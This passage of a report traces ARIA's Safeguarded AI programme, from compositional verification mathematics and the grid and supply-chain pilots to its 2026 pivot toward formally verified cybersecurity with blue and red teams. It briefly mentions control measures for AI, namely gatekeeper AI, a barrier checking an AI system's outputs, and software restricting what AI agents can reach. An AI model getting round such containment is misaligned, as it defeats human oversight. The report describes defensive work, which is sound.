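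The example comes from control theorist Eduardo Sontag's established work on stability, not from a pilot. Myers thanks James Fairbanks for suggesting the problem, and the acknowledgements mention no pilot. Capucci and Myers describe their subject as the abstract algebra of the method and leave practical tools to future work.

In principle, an engineer could apply the first rule to SAGEflex by giving each home's agent an export limit and proving once that no combination of permitted exports can push the voltage too high. The homes would not need to communicate. But the limits would have to be strict enough for the worst moment of the year, so they would waste much of the flexibility the project was trying to use.

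Capucci and Myers built on a broader framework by Libkind and Myers (2025), *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. ARIA had asked for one language general enough to cover more than twenty kinds of model. Libkind and Myers address this request directly by looking for a common algebra of how systems of any kind fit together, while accepting that people will go on using differential equations, Markov decision processes, Petri nets and other models. The framework does not determine which model a grid engineer should choose or how accurate that model has to be.

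Probability is less developed in the 2026 paper, but Capucci and Myers hope to extend their method to supermartingale certificates, the subject of Mirco Giacobbe's theory project at Birmingham. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected value never rises. Suppose such a quantity is never negative, starts at 0.0001 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 0.0001, because a higher chance would make the expected value rise. A certificate of this kind could establish the sort of limit that ARIA used as its example. The extension, which is still only a plan, would let engineers build a certificate for a whole grid from certificates for its parts.

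### Did the pilots change the theory?

There is no known public example of a theory team changing its problem because of a pilot's finding. This is fairly weak evidence that it never happened. Under the TA3 call, a pilot could mark material as "specification information", which nobody could share outside the programme without permission. A theorist might therefore have received a test problem and been unable to publish it.

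Some people worked in both areas. Yoshida led one of the 22 theory projects, on probabilistic rules for communication between independent programs, and took part in at least three pilots. In April 2025, HASH announced that she would develop "probabilistic session types", which are rules of this kind, as part of SAILS. But this was a plan from near the start of the project, which suggests that she brought an existing line of research to the supply chains.

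Petri nets are the closest link between a use and the mathematics. Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, described the company's approach in a post for the programme's notebook at Ink & Switch, a research lab. In an ordinary Petri net, a token might show that a batch of vaccine is in a lorry. HASH uses an extended kind whose tokens also have a temperature and a remaining shelf life, which change continuously and partly at random while the batch moves from lorry to warehouse or into quarantine. These nets are equivalent to a very general class of hybrid systems, so they can describe the goods' physical condition as well as the steps of the business process. The programme has produced Petrinaut, an open-source tool for such nets, which HASH now uses on its own platform. Vilkinsons also wrote that the programme certifies its "never" rules up to a small probability, which resolves the difficulty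 about faulty sensors.

ARIA suggested Petri nets for business processes in April 2024, before any pilot existed, so the theorists' interest in them does not seem to have come from supply chains. Amar Hadzihasanovic's theory project in Tallinn was about Petri nets, as was the work of another theory team, GLAIVE, which its members describe in the Manifund funding appeal *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*. According to the blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, Dalrymple later released all but a few theory teams from the main project and kept three lines of work: software for programming with category theory, the framework by Libkind and Myers, and example applications, one of which used Petri nets with data attached to the tokens. SAILS may have strengthened the case for keeping the Petri net example, but the post does not give it as a reason.

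The timetable also left little time for practical work to influence the theory. ARIA had planned to begin the second phase of theory in September 2025, but HASH's interviews ran throughout that year and the GradMAP paper appeared only in April 2026. Differences in terminology were another obstacle. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview published in June, HASH's technology chief Ciaran Morinan said it could take people a while to discover they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

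## The move to cybersecurity and what it left in place (November 2025 to December 2026)

ARIA gave up its planned cyber-physical demonstrations in two steps. First, it stopped selecting a non-profit organisation to receive £18 million to develop AI systems that would write models and find proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the money was meant to buy would soon arrive anyway. He already expected to choose none of the applicants, so when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, he agreed. Applications were due on 1 October (ARIA, 2025), and Dalrymple recalled that the deadline was close, so the decision probably dates from September.

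ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools in TA1. Dalrymple wanted them to serve software, hardware and teams of AI agents as well as the control of physical systems. He did not mention any change to TA3.

In early 2026, ARIA cancelled the second phase of TA3, for which ARIA (2024) had planned £8.4 million. The notice is undated, but ARIA refers in it to the November announcement as "late last year". Longterm Wiki, a reference site that runs automated checks on claims about grants, had recorded the cancellation by 25 March. ARIA let the existing pilots finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

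By 30 April 2026, when ARIA published *Term-limited by design*, Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann. Her new thesis, published in May, made cybersecurity the first focus of TA3.

### Why ARIA changed course

TA3 was supposed to show that a company could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper, as a safer alternative to a general-purpose chat service. This would reduce the danger only if people could not easily get the same abilities elsewhere. ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do serious harm as well as good. A carefully guarded grid controller will not stop criminals from using openly available AI to attack the grid.

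Ammann added in the May thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This weakens the 2024 economic argument that revenue from practical uses would help persuade rivals to show restraint. A profitable grid controller would still help the grid but would do less to prevent a race. ARIA therefore turned to "societal resilience", which means making society harder to damage.

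Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, because he expected AI to change society sooner, and feedback in information technology comes much faster than in physical industries.

None of these reasons concerns the pilots' results. ARIA announced the cancellation before the pilots' final deadline at the end of March, and it did not say that a pilot had failed or that the mathematics could not describe a grid.

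### A firewall for the power grid

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals along dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A firewall controls which messages get through, and a verified one comes with a proof that it does so correctly.

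An invented example shows what such a proof could cover. A control room sends numbered commands to an electricity substation, each with a digital signature that nobody else can produce. The firewall stores *c*, the highest number it has accepted. It passes on command number *n* only if the signature is valid and *n* > *c*, and then sets *c* to *n*. Since *c* never falls, no number can get through twice. An attacker who recorded yesterday's command to open a circuit breaker therefore cannot use it again today. The argument holds for every sequence of messages, including those that no tester would think of.

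The proof needs no equations for voltage or frequency, and it does not show that a genuine command is safe. If the control room orders the breaker open at the wrong moment, the firewall passes the order on. A gatekeeper of the kind planned in 2024 would have to predict how opening the breaker would affect the grid. The firewall would protect against attackers but would not address the harder problem of running the grid.

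Verified software had already withstood expert attackers in HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. HACMS built verified control software for vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, later became ARIA's chief executive.

The obstacle was the labour that verification required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an appeal to applicants, Ammann wrote that nobody could harden a power grid at that pace, but argued that AI could now do much of the slow work. On a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, off-the-shelf models wrote verified code from a specification in 82% of tasks in one programming language, but only 27% in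 another.

### The theory requirements in 2024 and 2026

Making cybersecurity the first use changed little in the mathematics ARIA wanted from TA1.1. Ammann wrote that adopting any single modelling language would limit what the tools could later be used for. She asked for a common base in which people could express and combine many specialised languages, and she expected category theory to provide it.

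| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of model | More than twenty, in one framework | A common base for many languages, including differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and hybrid systems |
| Uncertainty | Probability combined with nondeterminism | The same combination, under the names "Bayesian" and "Knightian" |
| Composition | Required | Required, with a library of results about what can be joined |
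| Certificates | At least barrier and branch-and-bound certificates | Both of these, along with supermartingales and others |
| Concurrency | Possible with models such as Petri nets | A stated direction for expansion, with its own list of uses |
| Software and hardware | Verified software left out of the TA3 call | Software first, then processors and the programs built into devices |
| Main users | Experts who are not mathematicians, helped by AI | AI agents, with people steering and auditing them |

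ARIA still refused to assume that a system has finitely many states, or that a finite list of numbers can describe each state. It required only that the state space be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact pieces covers it. On the number line, a piece is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points. The intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover the whole line, so the line is σ-compact.

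Some spaces with infinitely many dimensions qualify too. The temperature along a power cable can differ at every point, so no finite list records it exactly. For any fixed *k* and a cable of fixed length, the temperature profiles that stay between −*k* and *k* degrees and change by at most *k* degrees per metre form a compact set. Together, the sets for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on include every profile whose steepness has some limit. A model of a transmission line may need this generality, but a firewall with fixed memory has only finitely many states.

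Ammann again used the grid as an example when she explained why the tools should support neural certificates. Engineers may never find a neat formula proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable. They could instead train a second network to act as the certificate, for example as a Lyapunov function, and then check that it has the required properties. Even if the second network is hard to train, checking it should take far less work.

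The larger change was that AI agents were now meant to be the heaviest users of the tools. Ammann compared her aim with the relational model of 1970, the mathematical idea behind most modern databases. Many agents would work on copies of the same model at once, and the database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a correct proof offers no protection if the specification is wrong.

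When Ammann took over, ARIA said that existing TA1 contracts, funding and objectives would not change. ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes the theorists' task as modelling "a wide range of application domains", with no special mention of cybersecurity.

### What happened to the four original uses

All four uses survive in the May thesis, although none comes first.

Electricity grids feature most prominently. Ammann named grid balancing among the main benefits of success, and an appendix lists power station dispatch, forecasting and transmission line planning. Supply chains also appear in both, with vaccines and drugs as a separate entry. ARIA still features the SAILS pilot on its programme page and reports that the team is working with industrial partners to build and test its systems.

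The description of mobile networks has lost the most detail. The appendix mentions "telecommunications network optimisation" but not the beams and subchannels described in 2024, and the thesis's opening summary omits this use. The summary mentions the design of clinical trials, and the appendix moves their optimisation to a different category, scientific modelling, alongside epidemics and climate.

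The appendix puts the other three uses under "operational decision-support and optimisation", separately from control systems. In decision support, a planning tool recommends an action with a guarantee relative to a formal model, and a person can decide whether to follow it. This fits what HASH heard from supply chain planners, who wanted to approve an AI system's decisions, though Ammann did not cite the pilot as a reason. She also kept the option of automatic control with a certified backup.

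She suggested that the right thing to check in scientific models might be consistency instead of correctness. To prove a firewall correct, engineers compare the program with an exact description of what it should do. Nobody has such a description of an epidemic or an economy. The evidence comes from many sources and researchers may disagree about what causes what, but they can still check whether their claims are consistent with one another.

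Suppose a survey in a city of one million people finds that between 2% and 3% are infected, which is 20,000 to 30,000 people. Hospitals have admitted 600 patients from the same wave of infection, and doctors believe that between 1% and 1.5% of infected people need admission, which would imply 40,000 to 60,000 infections. The two ranges do not overlap, so at least one of the claims must be wrong, although the comparison does not show which. If the doctors revise their range to between 2% and 4%, the hospital figures imply 15,000 to 30,000 infections, which is consistent with the survey.

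The revised claims could be consistent and still all be false, so a consistency check cannot support the kind of guarantee ARIA first wanted. Checking consistency is a more realistic aim for the subjects Dickson considered hardest to model, but choosing it means accepting part of his objection.

### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA opened a £20 million call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build and verify software that matters for security. One independent "red team" would attack everything they built. Each eight-week cycle would include six weeks to build and verify, one for the attack, and one to study the results and choose the next target.

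ARIA argued in the call that attackers have an advantage only because of how people build software today. Attacks through code depend on finding an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If a proof rules out all such behaviour, no such input exists. ARIA limited this claim to what it called "pure cyber", which excludes attacks that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems or use physical methods such as measuring a chip's power use.

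ARIA estimated that a robust solution to cybersecurity would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide, thousands of times the value it sought from other uses. The estimate relies partly on a projection of the cost of cybercrime that ARIA called "naive". A single component could capture only a small part of that value, but even a thousandth would be a billion pounds a year.

By December 2026, ARIA had backed eight projects with £22 million, which was more projects and more money than it had planned. The aims it gives as examples are containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Neither is specific to grids or any of the other original uses.

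The call remains open to further blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the closing date for one round, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA's *Funding* lists the call as rolling. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter but may fund none of them.

### Early tests against wider mathematics

Cybersecurity lets ARIA find mistakes quickly. A team that began in September 2026 could complete up to eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027, whereas each TA3 pilot lasted 12 to 15 months. A successful attack immediately shows that a specification or an assumption was wrong. In the earlier grid example, engineers would have needed more than eleven years of observation to confirm that their model was accurate enough. A week is long enough to expose a serious error, although a week without a successful attack is much weaker evidence than those years of observation.

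However, software tests only part of the theory. ARIA gave six example targets in the call: software that manages a private network, two widely used programs for secure connections, a barrier that checks an AI system's outputs, a proof checker, and a system that restricts what AI agents can reach. None of them requires a model of a physical process that changes continuously.

The cybersecurity examples do use nondeterminism, because a proof about a secure connection has to cover anything an attacker might send. One example also requires the proof to hold for every order in which simultaneous events could occur. Composition matters too, since the same proof assumes that the cryptographic library and the operating system work correctly, and other teams can verify those parts separately. The first rule in Capucci and Myers's paper suits this kind of reasoning, but their work on Lyapunov functions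 has no obvious role in it.

Probability hardly appears in most of the examples. The main exception is the program that secures web traffic, because cryptographers usually call a system secure if an attacker has only a very small chance of success. Even there, the modeller need not estimate how often generators fail or how much wind will blow. All the projects could succeed without showing that credal sets or supermartingale certificates work on a real problem.

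After ordinary software, ARIA wants to verify programs that run on many machines at once, then code together with the hardware it runs on, then the programs inside physical devices, and eventually energy, transport and supply chains. Its list of later uses includes the software in power electronics, which could be a good intermediate step. The program that controls a home battery's current is small, but proving that the current stays within its limits also requires equations for the circuit. Engineers could test the system on a bench before modelling a whole grid.

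Ammann left open whether progress would justify another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that December, so unless ARIA extends it, projects from such a call would probably have less time than the original pilots. She expected the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ended.
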